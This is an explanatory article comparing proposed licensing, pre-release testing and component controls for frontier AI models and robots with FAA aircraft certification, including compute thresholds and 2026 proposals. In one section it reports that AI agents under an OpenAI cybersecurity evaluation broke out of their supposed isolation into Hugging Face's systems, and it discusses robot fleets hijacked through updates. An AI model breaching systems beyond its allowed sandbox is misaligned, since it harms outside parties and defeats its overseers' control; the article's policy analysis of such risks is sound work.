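# Licensing, testing and component restrictions for advanced robots and AI, compared with aviation certification

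## The proposed controls and how aircraft are certified

In many countries a company may not sell an airliner or a new medicine until a public authority has approved it. Since 2023 some researchers, AI companies and lawmakers have argued for similar controls on frontier models, general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Others want such controls on advanced robots, mobile machines such as humanoids that sense their surroundings and act with some autonomy. The precedent they cite most often is aircraft certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

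### Licences, tests and restrictions on parts

The proposals draw on three controls. One is a licence, which a firm or person must hold to carry out some activity, such as training a model or operating a robot. In September 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing for AI. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) describes their plan, under which a new independent body would license companies that build "high-risk" or advanced general-purpose models.

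A pre-release test evaluates the product, regardless of who made it. Under approval regulation, a product cannot legally be sold until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for applying this approach to frontier models, extends it to development as well as sale. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that outside testers examine the most powerful models, including Anthropic's, and that the government have the power to block any that pose unacceptable risks.

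A component restriction limits what anyone can build by limiting who may make, import, buy or install a part. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes something close to this for robots. Each machine would have only the hardware and software its task needs, and some combinations of capabilities would be banned.

Each control leaves a gap. A licensed firm can still make a bad product, a reckless user can get hold of a well-tested one, and a ban on one part does not prevent someone from building a dangerous machine out of permitted parts. Aviation uses all three controls. Pilots need licences, designs must pass tests, and parts are strictly regulated. Anyone who knows, or should know, that a replacement part will probably be installed on a certified aircraft may make it only by one of a few permitted routes.

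### The case for acting before release

All three controls rest partly on the premise that buyers cannot judge the danger for themselves. *Certified Safe* illustrates this with the disaster that brought approval regulation to American medicine. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company developed a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, and shipped it around the country, mainly for children with strep throat. Nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, which parents could not have detected by looking at the bottle. More than 100 people died. The following year Congress required drug makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

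Aircraft are a less clear-cut case, since an airline employs engineers who can question a manufacturer about its wing, but passengers and people who live under the flight path cannot. Most customers of an AI company are in the passengers' position. The developer may be surprised too, because some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow, although researchers dispute how real these jumps are. *Certified Safe* also points out that many of the people exposed to a large-scale failure would be neither developers nor users, so bargaining between seller and buyer would not protect them.

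The other premise is that for some harms, a remedy after the sale comes too late. In 1937 inspectors could still track down bottles of the drug, and they recovered 234 gallons. But a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, fit in a single computer file, and anyone who copies that file has the model permanently. Vermeer and colleagues make a different argument about robots. They fear that a single software update could put millions of machines in homes and streets under hostile control, and they want safer designs now because standards and habits are easier to change before the machines spread.

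The strength of this second premise depends on the product. It is strong for a model whose weights have leaked or been published. It is weaker for a model that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw within hours, though even a few hours might be enough for a serious cyberattack. Robots could receive a repair through the same update channel as an attack. The RAND scenario is a projection from trends in robotics and AI, and no attack on that scale has happened.

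Amodei himself raises two of the general objections to regulating early. Regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated trade-offs, and a technology's effects are hard to foresee until they have become hard to manage (the Collingridge dilemma). For these reasons Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Amodei now thinks the risks are definite enough to test for. His evidence is mostly about cybersecurity, where he cites Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview model. His case on biological weapons and on AI systems acting outside human control still rests on forecasts of what may soon follow. Vermeer and colleagues concede that few, if any, broad restrictions on robots would avoid economic costs, because the mobility and dexterity that make a robot useful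 also make a hijacked one dangerous.

### An airliner's path through certification

Certification is a formal finding that a design, factory, part or individual machine meets stated requirements. An airliner needs several such findings, which build on one another. Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations sets out the procedure, and the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* gives the current text. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the work into seven phases and lists what the manufacturer and the agency each do.

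The manufacturer begins by briefing the FAA on the aircraft and applying for a type certificate, which approves a design rather than any single aircraft built to it. The application includes a drawing of the aircraft from three sides and some preliminary data. The FAA assigns a project manager and starts a risk assessment, but nobody has established anything about safety yet. The design must generally meet the requirements in force on the day the manufacturer applied. An application for an airliner normally lasts five years. If the manufacturer takes longer, it must apply again or meet the requirements in force on a later date.

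Next the FAA settles the certification basis, the list of requirements the design has to meet. Most of these come from existing airworthiness standards. Where the aircraft has a novel feature that the standards do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which must provide a level of safety equivalent to the existing rules. It can also grant exemptions, or accept that another feature of the aircraft makes up for a requirement the design does not meet. The manufacturer may argue for such alternatives, but the FAA decides. This process relies on an extensive set of existing standards, which frontier AI lacks. *Certified Safe* lists drafting specific and comprehensive requirements among the five major obstacles to its own plan.

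Once the list is fixed, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on how the manufacturer will show compliance. The manufacturer drafts certification plans that name the test, analysis, inspection or simulation it will use for each regulation. FAA staff check that the methods are technically sound and agree on a schedule with the manufacturer. Because this happens before the results are known, a manufacturer cannot easily switch to an easier test after failing a hard one.

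The manufacturer then carries out and pays for most of the analysis and tests. It must show that materials, parts and assembly match the drawings, and it may not change anything between that check and presenting the aircraft to the FAA for testing unless the agency allows it. Even a prototype needs an experimental certificate to fly. Before the official flight tests, the manufacturer must complete the necessary ground tests, show that the structure complies, and submit a report of its own flights signed by its test pilot.

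The eCFR text requires at least 300 hours of flights to check reliability if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type new to certificated aircraft, and at least 150 hours otherwise. If the company's test pilot is unable or unwilling to make one of the required flights, testing stops until the company has corrected the problem. Three hundred hours of flying will expose frequent faults but rarely one that occurs once in millions of flights, which is why so much of the safety case for an airliner rests on engineering analysis.

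At the end of testing, the manufacturer signs a statement that it has complied with every applicable requirement. The FAA must itself find that the design meets the requirements, or makes up for any it misses, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. It then issues the type certificate, which includes the drawings, the operating limits and any special conditions. The certificate lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or ends it.

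An applicant who meets the requirements is "entitled" to the certificate, so the FAA may not refuse a compliant airliner because it dislikes the company or doubts that the market needs another one. Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism in AI testing, and a similar legal entitlement would be one way to provide it. The FAA also delegates some safety findings to company employees and private bodies, who act on its behalf. *Type Certification* (2023), a revision of the FAA's internal order on the process, accordingly covers "persons and organizations designated by the Administrator" as well as the agency's own offices.

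The factory needs approval too, because a good design can still be built badly. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, agency staff audit the manufacturer's organisation, plant and quality system before issuing a production certificate and a record of the products it covers. The quality system must include control of suppliers, calibrated measuring equipment, a test flight of each aircraft (unless the manufacturer exports it unassembled) and a way of making discarded parts unusable. The manufacturer must also name an accountable manager with authority over production. It normally has six months after the type certificate is issued to obtain a production certificate, and the FAA inspects each aircraft itself during that time. A company can sell its type certificate to another firm but not its production certificate, because the latter certifies how one particular organisation works.

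Every aircraft that leaves the factory then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which establishes that it conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. The registered owner applies to the FAA for it. If the aircraft is new and comes from a certified factory, the FAA issues the certificate "without further showing", although the agency may still inspect the aircraft. The factory audit thus replaces a full examination of each aircraft, which would hardly be practical with mass production. The certificate transfers with the aircraft to a new owner and remains in force only as long as maintenance and alterations follow the rules.

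The approvals described so far do not allow anyone to carry paying passengers. The captain of an airliner needs an airline transport pilot certificate, which ordinarily takes 1,500 hours of flying, a rating for that type of aircraft and a current medical certificate. An FAA inspector or FAA-designated examiner signs off the flight test. The airline needs an air carrier certificate, which the FAA grants after examining the company's managers, manuals, training and maintenance. The accompanying operations specifications set out what kinds of flying the airline may do. Unlike the earlier approvals, which cover things, these are licences in the strict sense because they cover the competence of people and organisations.

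The last element, continued airworthiness, has no end date. It consists of the repair, reporting and correction duties that keep an approved aircraft legal to fly. The manufacturer must supply maintenance instructions with the aircraft and keep them up to date. When it determines that one of a list of failures has occurred, such as an engine failure or a fire caused by faulty equipment, it generally has 24 hours to tell the FAA. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or modify every aircraft of the type.

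Sometimes the FAA goes further and reopens designs it approved long ago. In 2001, five years after a fuel-tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 off Long Island, the FAA ordered holders of type certificates for larger turbine-powered airliners to review their fuel tanks again for anything that might ignite the vapour. The order, which still appears at the head of Part 21 in the eCFR, covered certificates issued from 1958 onwards and gave most holders about 18 months to comply.

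### How the regime arose

Until 1926 the federal government had no general system for licensing pilots or approving aircraft. The Air Commerce Act of that year made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and writing traffic rules. Much of the young industry had asked for the law because it believed that, without federal safety standards, the public would not trust aeroplanes and investors would not pay for them. The department issued its first type certificate in March 1927, for the Buhl Airster, a small biplane.

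In 1938 Congress moved these powers to a separate Civil Aeronautics Authority, which also regulated fares and routes. Two years later President Roosevelt split the work between the Civil Aeronautics Administration, which certified pilots and aircraft and ran air traffic control, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which wrote the safety rules and investigated accidents. This division ended after a series of mid-air collisions, the worst of which killed 128 people over the Grand Canyon in June 1956. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 combined rulemaking, certification and traffic control in a new Federal Aviation Agency, which was renamed the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967.

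This history gives mixed support to the case for regulating AI or robots early. The first law came before mass air travel, but aircraft had already been crashing for two decades, and later reforms followed disasters. Vermeer and colleagues, who cite the FAA as a precedent while calling their examples imperfect, want lawmakers to act on robots before any catastrophe or near miss. Aviation shows that layered approvals can work once regulators know how the machines fail, but it offers much less guidance on writing rules before then.

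### Counterparts for AI models and robots

AI inside an aircraft already falls under this system. Corrigan and colleagues found that the FAA's existing powers generally cover AI in onboard systems and air traffic control, but with gaps in areas such as software assurance and testing. General-purpose models and humanoid robots face no comparable federal certification process. Amodei cites transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but disclosure is a lighter duty than winning approval. The rules for robots depend on the type of machine. Commercial drone pilots need an FAA certificate, and driverless-car companies need permits in California. Makers of household robots, like makers of other consumer products, must report dangerous defects to the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission.

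Some of the gaps in the table below have a technical cause. Copies of a model file are identical, so a production certificate would have little to certify. Deployments vary in the tools, instructions and safeguards that surround the model in a given product, so the closest thing to an airworthiness certificate would have to apply to the deployment. "None" in the table means none in US law.

| Aviation approval | Nearest counterpart for AI models | Nearest counterpart for robots |
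|---|---|---|
| Experimental certificate (prototype may fly) | None. *Certified Safe* proposes an authorisation before training begins | California testing permits for driverless cars; none for humanoids |
| Type certificate (design) | None. Amodei proposes outside testing and a government power to block release | None for humanoids. Vermeer and colleagues suggest mandatory standards before sale |
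| Production certificate (factory) | None, and little need, since copies are identical | None. Some makers pay for private quality audits |
| Airworthiness certificate (single aircraft) | None. It would have to cover a single deployment | None. Vermeer and colleagues warn that inspection might not scale to large fleets |
| Pilot certificate | None | FAA remote pilot certificate for commercial drones; none for humanoids |
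| Air carrier certificate (operator) | None. The 2023 Senate framework would license developers | California deployment permits for driverless cars; none for humanoids |
| Continued airworthiness duties | Partial: incident reports under state transparency laws | Partial: defect reports for consumer products |

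## Deciding which systems need approval and at what point

The FAA rarely has to ask whether something is an aircraft. A regulator of AI models or robots would first have to decide which systems its rules cover. It would then have to decide whether developers need permission before building a system, before testing it or only before selling it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early outline of the choices. Its contributors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They described options ranging from registration and reporting, to a supervisory authority that can punish violations, to licences for deploying frontier models and possibly for developing them. They wanted the rules to cover models that *could* have severely dangerous capabilities, because some precautions have to be in place before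 anyone knows whether a model has them. As a first filter, they suggested covering models trained with a very large amount of compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They acknowledged that their definition of frontier models was too imprecise for use in law.

### Compute, money, capability and use

Compute has practical advantages as a trigger for approval. A developer can estimate it before training starts, an inspector can check it, and a very large training run needs a data centre that is hard to hide. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. No model had exceeded that threshold when Salvador wrote in 2024.

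A fixed compute threshold lets more capable models avoid review as algorithms improve. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. If the law set its threshold at 10^26, a developer could then match the performance of a model at the threshold with a ninth of the compute. To keep up, legislators would have to lower the threshold by a factor of ten about every 2.1 years.

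Salvador cites an estimate close to threefold, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a factor of about 2.8 a year. Hardware is also improving, and the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. Together, these trends cut the cost of a fixed capability about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost about $600,000 in 2028. Salvador quotes a similar forecast of $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030.

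If a regulator kept lowering the threshold as a given capability came to need less computing power, it would eventually be supervising anyone with a handful of data-centre chips, which cost about $30,000 each in 2024. Whether the threshold should fall or rise depends on its purpose. It has to fall if the concern is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, but it can rise as the largest models grow if the concern is what the largest and least understood models might do. Salvador counts this among the "deep" challenges, meaning those that need much more work before approval regulation could succeed. He suggests tiers, with reporting duties at the bottom and full certification at the top, and an agency that can change the thresholds itself.

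A developer's revenue or spending is the other trigger that a regulator can check in advance. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed transparency rules for companies with annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The proposal that Amodei and Anthropic published in June 2026 covers a model only if training took more than 10^25 operations and the developer either earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

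A financial test spares universities and start-ups from paperwork they cannot afford, but it measures a company's ability to comply and is a poor guide to how dangerous its product is. Under Anthropic's formula, a firm with $200 million in revenue and a $600 million research budget could train a model using 10^26 operations and remain exempt. Anthropic now proposes a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers. When California was considering that bill, Anthropic called its threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

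Tested capability is much closer to the actual concern. A rule could apply to any model that scores above a certain level on a test of, for example, finding and exploiting software flaws. But nobody can run the test until the model exists, so regulators cannot use the results to decide who needs permission to train. The rule also depends on the quality of the tests, and a developer who wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to test thoroughly. The natural arrangement is to require testing for models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and then base the next steps on the results.

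Intended use works well as a test for which narrow products need approval. The EU's AI Act applies its "high-risk" duties to systems for listed purposes, such as screening job applicants, and to AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use. It may draft letters in one product and control laboratory equipment in another. Salvador would therefore use compute to decide whether the rules cover a model, then intended deployment to decide which requirements apply. A model that only trusted employees may use would face fewer requirements on social bias than one open to the public.

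### How aviation grades its demands

Aviation rules set several thresholds for approval. Regulators require more evidence when a possible crash would involve more energy and when it would endanger more people, many of whom never chose the risk.

Small drones face the lightest requirements. Under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, a commercial operator may fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms) without an airworthiness certificate, although the pilot needs a remote pilot certificate. The rules are stricter for flights over people. For a drone weighing 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less, the only added requirement is that it have no exposed rotating parts that could cut skin. For a heavier drone, the manufacturer generally must show that an impact would injure a person no more than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy, or 25 foot-pounds (34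 joules) if the drone stays away from open-air crowds and the operator accepts further limits. A drone that meets neither limit needs an airworthiness certificate for routine flights over people.

Light-sport aircraft fall in the middle. Their manufacturers do not need a type certificate, but they declare that the aircraft meets standards that industry committees wrote and the FAA accepted. The FAA then issues an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. Until recently the category was limited to two-seat aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (600 kilograms), or slightly more for seaplanes. In July 2025 the FAA rewrote it in a rule called MOSAIC (Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification). The rule abolishes the weight limit and admits aeroplanes with up to four seats, a top speed of no more than 250 knots and a stalling speed, in landing configuration, of no more than 61 knots.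 The new certification rules took effect in July 2026.

Weight was a convenient proxy for danger, but limiting it penalised sturdier structures and additional safety equipment. Stalling speed is more closely related to the hazard, because an aeroplane that can fly slowly can also hit the ground slowly, and the energy of an impact rises with the square of speed. The FAA could switch to stalling speed because it had two decades of experience with the category and a suitable physical quantity to use instead of weight. This is relevant to anyone drafting a compute threshold for AI, although no one has yet found a measure for language models equivalent to stalling speed.

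The FAA requires type certificates for aircraft above the light-sport category. Part 23 covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds (8,600 kilograms) or less, and divides them into four levels by number of seats. Larger aeroplanes fall under Part 25, the standards for airliners, and go through the full process described in the previous section.

Robots would fit such a scale more easily than models do, because their mass, speed and force can be measured. A 35-kilogram humanoid walking at 2 metres a second has a kinetic energy (half the mass times the square of the speed) of 70 joules. That is about twice the higher drone limit, although a collision would transfer only part of it. If the same robot topples and its centre of mass drops 60 centimetres, gravity adds roughly another 200 joules. A rule based only on walking speed would not cover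 this larger hazard, or the robot's hands, which can crush a finger while the rest of the machine stands still. A sensible trigger for approval would include mass, speed and force, and probably height as well.

An approval threshold based on weight and speed would not catch the danger that worries Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, a hostile takeover of many robots at once. A light, slow machine could pass every physical test and still be a problem if one company can reprogramme a million of them overnight. The number of machines that share an update channel is the better trigger for requiring approval against that risk. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside assessment when self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, whatever the machine weighs.

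### A certification process that starts before training

Salvador adapts the FAA's type certification into a process for frontier models, run by a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. The process has five phases, each ending with an approval gate. The first phase is mainly a filter, in which the developer talks informally with the agency while still choosing a design and reports how much compute it plans to use. Projects below 10^26 operations normally leave the process here, but the agency may keep a project that falls just short of that threshold or has an unusual design.

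A developer above the threshold then applies for a training authorisation. The application describes the model and its data, states how many operations each stage of training will use, and names the data centres, whose security must match the value of what they will hold. Developers routinely save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the applicant must forecast how each will perform, within a stated margin. A board of outside experts and agency officials examines the reasoning behind the forecasts. The forecasts determine which precautions the developer needs, with a buffer in case the model turns out more capable than expected. Salvador argues that this gives developers a reason to be accurate, because forecasting too high means paying for unnecessary security and forecasting too low risks a halt partway through training.

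The agency monitors training, which takes several months. The developer tests every checkpoint, and if the results fall outside the margin of its forecasts, it must revise the forecasts and perhaps strengthen its precautions. In Salvador's example of an extreme case, a model matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still expected to improve a great deal. The board could then order a pause.

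The other job is to write the certification basis for release. Aviation requirements can be very exact. One that Salvador quotes requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. He wants each AI requirement to be similarly specific and to have a test that can show whether the model meets it. He also wants the full list to be sufficient evidence of safety by itself. New abilities would lead to special conditions, like the 32 the FAA wrote for the Airbus A380. For instance, if checkpoints show that a model will be able to browse the web by itself, the agency might require it to obey the files that list which pages automated visitors should avoid. Meanwhile, the developer drafts a plan of its tests for each requirement.

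After training, the developer runs the tests, using methods designed to draw out the model's worst behaviour. It then uses the results to argue that it has met each requirement. Agency staff have full access to the model. They repeat a sample of the experiments, which they may choose without telling the developer, and can add their own tests. If the model fails, the developer can modify it and repeat a large share of the tests, or ask for approval for a narrower use.

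A developer whose model is approved receives a model deployment card, which lists the permitted uses and their conditions. Any other deployment is illegal. The card comes with instructions for continued safety, much as an aircraft comes with maintenance instructions. These instructions govern the fifth phase, which lasts as long as the model is in use.

Salvador's proposed structure closely resembles the FAA's, with the large difference that a developer would need permission to build a system. Boeing needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype, but not to build one.

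### Why control training as well as release

Salvador gives several reasons for requiring approval at the training stage. The main one is theft. A model's weights are valuable as soon as they exist, and a foreign intelligence service could copy them the day after training, before any product launch, so security has to be in place before training starts. Another reason is hidden use. A company could train a model under supervision, then secretly copy it and use it internally without ever applying to release it. Salvador considers covert deployment among the hardest violations to detect, whereas a huge training run is comparatively easy to spot, so requiring approval at training involves the regulator while the activity is still visible.

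He would accept phasing in the regime. A first version might cover only release, with the training gate added when models become more attractive to thieves.

An incident in July 2026 tests the argument. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in several days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible.

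A rule that applied only to release would not have covered this incident, because the agents harmed an outside company during a test, with no customer involved. The incident thus supports Salvador's general claim that regulating only deployment is too late, but it is weaker evidence for his remedy. Most of the security in his training authorisation is meant to keep intruders away from the weights, whereas here OpenAI's own agents caused harm outside the company. His scheme does call for dangerous experiments to take place in protected environments, but OpenAI believed it had isolated its agents, so requiring approval would have helped only if an inspector had found the flaw in that isolation.

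The incident suggests instead that developers should need approval after training and before hazardous testing, with an independent check that the test environment is sealed. Aviation already does this with the experimental certificate, which can restrict where a prototype flies. Approval regulation would increase the need for this step, because the regulator would require more tests of dangerous abilities, each of which gives a model another chance to escape. It would also want developers to push their models harder in those tests.

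### Whether approval regulation suits AI at all

The most careful objections are in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), which takes drug regulation as its model. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two elements of approval regulation, mandatory testing and a veto, strengthen each other. A company tests thoroughly because the regulator may refuse the product, and it behaves well because it will soon need approval for another. They then list the conditions that make this work for medicines and ask whether frontier AI meets them.

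Every patient who takes a drug receives the same molecule, so regulators can pool the experience of thousands of people. An AI model, however, changes when its developer retrains it, a customer fine-tunes it on new data, or someone else connects it to software tools that give it new abilities. It is unclear which of these changes produce a new model that needs a new approval, or how much regulators can learn about other versions from an accident involving one.

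Aviation offers a partial answer, since aircraft change too. Part 21 separates minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength or reliability, from major ones, which need fresh approval. A redesign extensive enough to require a substantially complete new investigation needs a new type certificate. Salvador similarly proposes more retesting for larger changes, and his deployment card ties the approval to a particular setting. This approach could work where the developer keeps the model on its own servers. It fails once the weights are public, because anyone can then modify the model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that those who do so often lack the expertise and inside information to test the result.

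Carpenter and Ezell also object that people have no basis for estimating the probability of many harms from AI, even when they can describe them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. With drugs, by contrast, regulators know that liver damage is possible, how to measure it and roughly how often to expect it. There may also be AI harms that nobody has thought of yet, and testers tend to examine the scenarios they already have in mind. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the financial stress tests that regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

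Salvador concedes much of this. The FAA can require that a commercial space launch have an expected casualty count of no more than 0.0001 from the hazards the rule covers, and he does not think anyone could calculate such a figure for a frontier model. But he replies that certification may not need one. A regulator could require developers to reduce each known risk as far as is reasonably practicable, provided that the risk is already below a level everyone would call unacceptable. Many safety rules don't depend on a probability estimate. For example, the FAA requires that a flight attendant be able to enter the cockpit in an emergency because someone foresaw that the pilots might collapse, and this rule is useful even if nobody knows how often that happens.

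This works well for hazards that somebody has imagined but does little for the others. Salvador accepts that compiling a complete list of requirements may be the hardest part of his plan. He suggests starting with broad principles and replacing them with exact rules as experience accumulates. That seems right, but the first certificates would then guarantee much less than an aircraft's type certificate does, and a regulator would have to say so.

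The third problem is that withholding approval may not contain the risks. A drug that fails its trials usually sits on a shelf and harms nobody. But an unreleased model can be stolen, a competitor may build something similar, and developers in countries without such rules don't need approval. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international standards matter more for AI than for medicine. The risk of theft is a reason to require approval for training, a possibility they also raise. Domestic rules can't solve the problem of foreign developers. The history of medicine gives some reason for hope, because Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States and moved towards the stricter American approach rather than weakening it.

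Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that anyone could enforce the testing. Even the FDA struggles to enforce testing after it has approved a drug and can no longer veto its release. Companies promised to carry out 85 studies after the agency approved their drugs in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. This counts against relying on duties that begin after release and makes the veto look more valuable, provided that the regulator can see the tests behind its decision.

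They do not claim that approval regulation for AI is impossible. American drug law began in 1906 without a government veto over most medicines, added one in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Lighter rules on AI, such as reporting and registration, could build regulatory knowledge in the same way. They acknowledge that this gradual approach has a weakness, because the worst outcomes may be hard to recover from and there may be no opportunity to learn from them.

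### Rules and proposals in 2026

None of the main rules or proposals goes as far as Salvador's plan. Amodei takes the FAA as his model, but his version applies the government's veto to deployment. Developers would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. At least one independent evaluator would review the results. The government could then "block or deter" a release, with fines that are linked to global revenue and rise for repeated violations. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out the full proposal, under which developers would answer to an agency with authority to act on the test results. Amodei thinks stricter controls may become necessary if models come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

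OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot stop a deployment. The evaluator therefore inspects models but does not approve them, and a company that dislikes the findings can release its model anyway.

Federal policy is even further from a veto. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in 2026, set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies and expressly imposes no licensing requirement. Days later, Roll Call reported, six House members from both parties released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the federal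 rules that would replace them as a baseline of transparency and accountability standards. Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

The EU goes further than American law but does not license frontier models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models because of their abilities or reach. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may release the model without waiting for approval, although the Commission can later require it to restrict or withdraw the model. High-risk systems do need an assessment before sale, though the company can often do this itself. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending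 law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

China comes closest to requiring approval before launch. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that can influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch. The requirement depends on the service's audience, and much of the assessment concerns whether the service produces prohibited content. The measures exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they too would not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

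| Rule or proposal | Status | Trigger | Required test | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Signed 2026 | New frontier models whose developers volunteer them | Federal agency review | None |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer's own risk assessments, which it must summarise publicly | None |
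| Anthropic's framework | Proposal, June 2026 | More than 10^25 operations, plus AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | Developer's tests in four risk areas, with independent review | Government may block or deter deployment |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025 | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests | No prior approval; the Commission can require withdrawal |
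| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Intended use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Conformity assessment, often by the provider | No legal sale without the assessment |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment | In practice, the regulator can withhold the filing |

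*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington policy institute CSIS, compares state and international rules up to June 2026. It found that the strictest US state bills had failed, and that the laws that passed mostly required developers to do things the industry was already doing.

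## Setting a safety target and working out how much testing it takes

A regulator that requires approval has to decide how safe a product must be and what evidence would prove it. In aviation, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers have to show that it meets the target in other ways. Those methods matter more for AI and robots than the number itself.

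### The one-in-a-billion target

The requirement comes from section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards for airliners, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way to comply. The manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and sorts them by their effects. A catastrophic failure, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aeroplane, must be "extremely improbable", meaning an average probability of about one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. The limit is about once in ten million hours for a failure that might kill or seriously injure a few people, and about once in 100,000 hours for one that might cause lesser injuries or significantly increase the crew's workload.

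British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. This gave a limit of 10^-7 per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every such failure was impractical, so they assumed an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and allowed each a hundredth of the total. The one-in-a-billion target therefore applies to each kind of failure separately. A regulator who adopted it as the limit for all deaths caused by a robot would be setting a limit a hundred times stricter than the 10^-7 total used for Concorde.

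The target also leaves out mistakes by pilots and mechanics, because the FAA does not think anyone can usefully calculate how likely they are. The FAA does not treat the figures as goals for the accident rate. A calculation that meets the target does not make a design acceptable if experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimated that even if the one-in-a-billion requirement were met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They considered the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many systems that could fail this badly, but they doubted that anyone could show that software met it.

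### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(-λn), which is about 5% when λn equals 3. So if the machine runs for n hours without failing, its makers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n, because a machine with a higher rate would fail in at least 95% of such tests.

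To show a rate below one per billion hours, the makers therefore need 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand machines running day and night accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so the test would take about 342 years. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, or 540 years.

| Severity of failure | Aviation limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 machines running nonstop |
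|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10^-5 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 10^-7 | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 10^-9 | 3 billion | 342 years |

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli published a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

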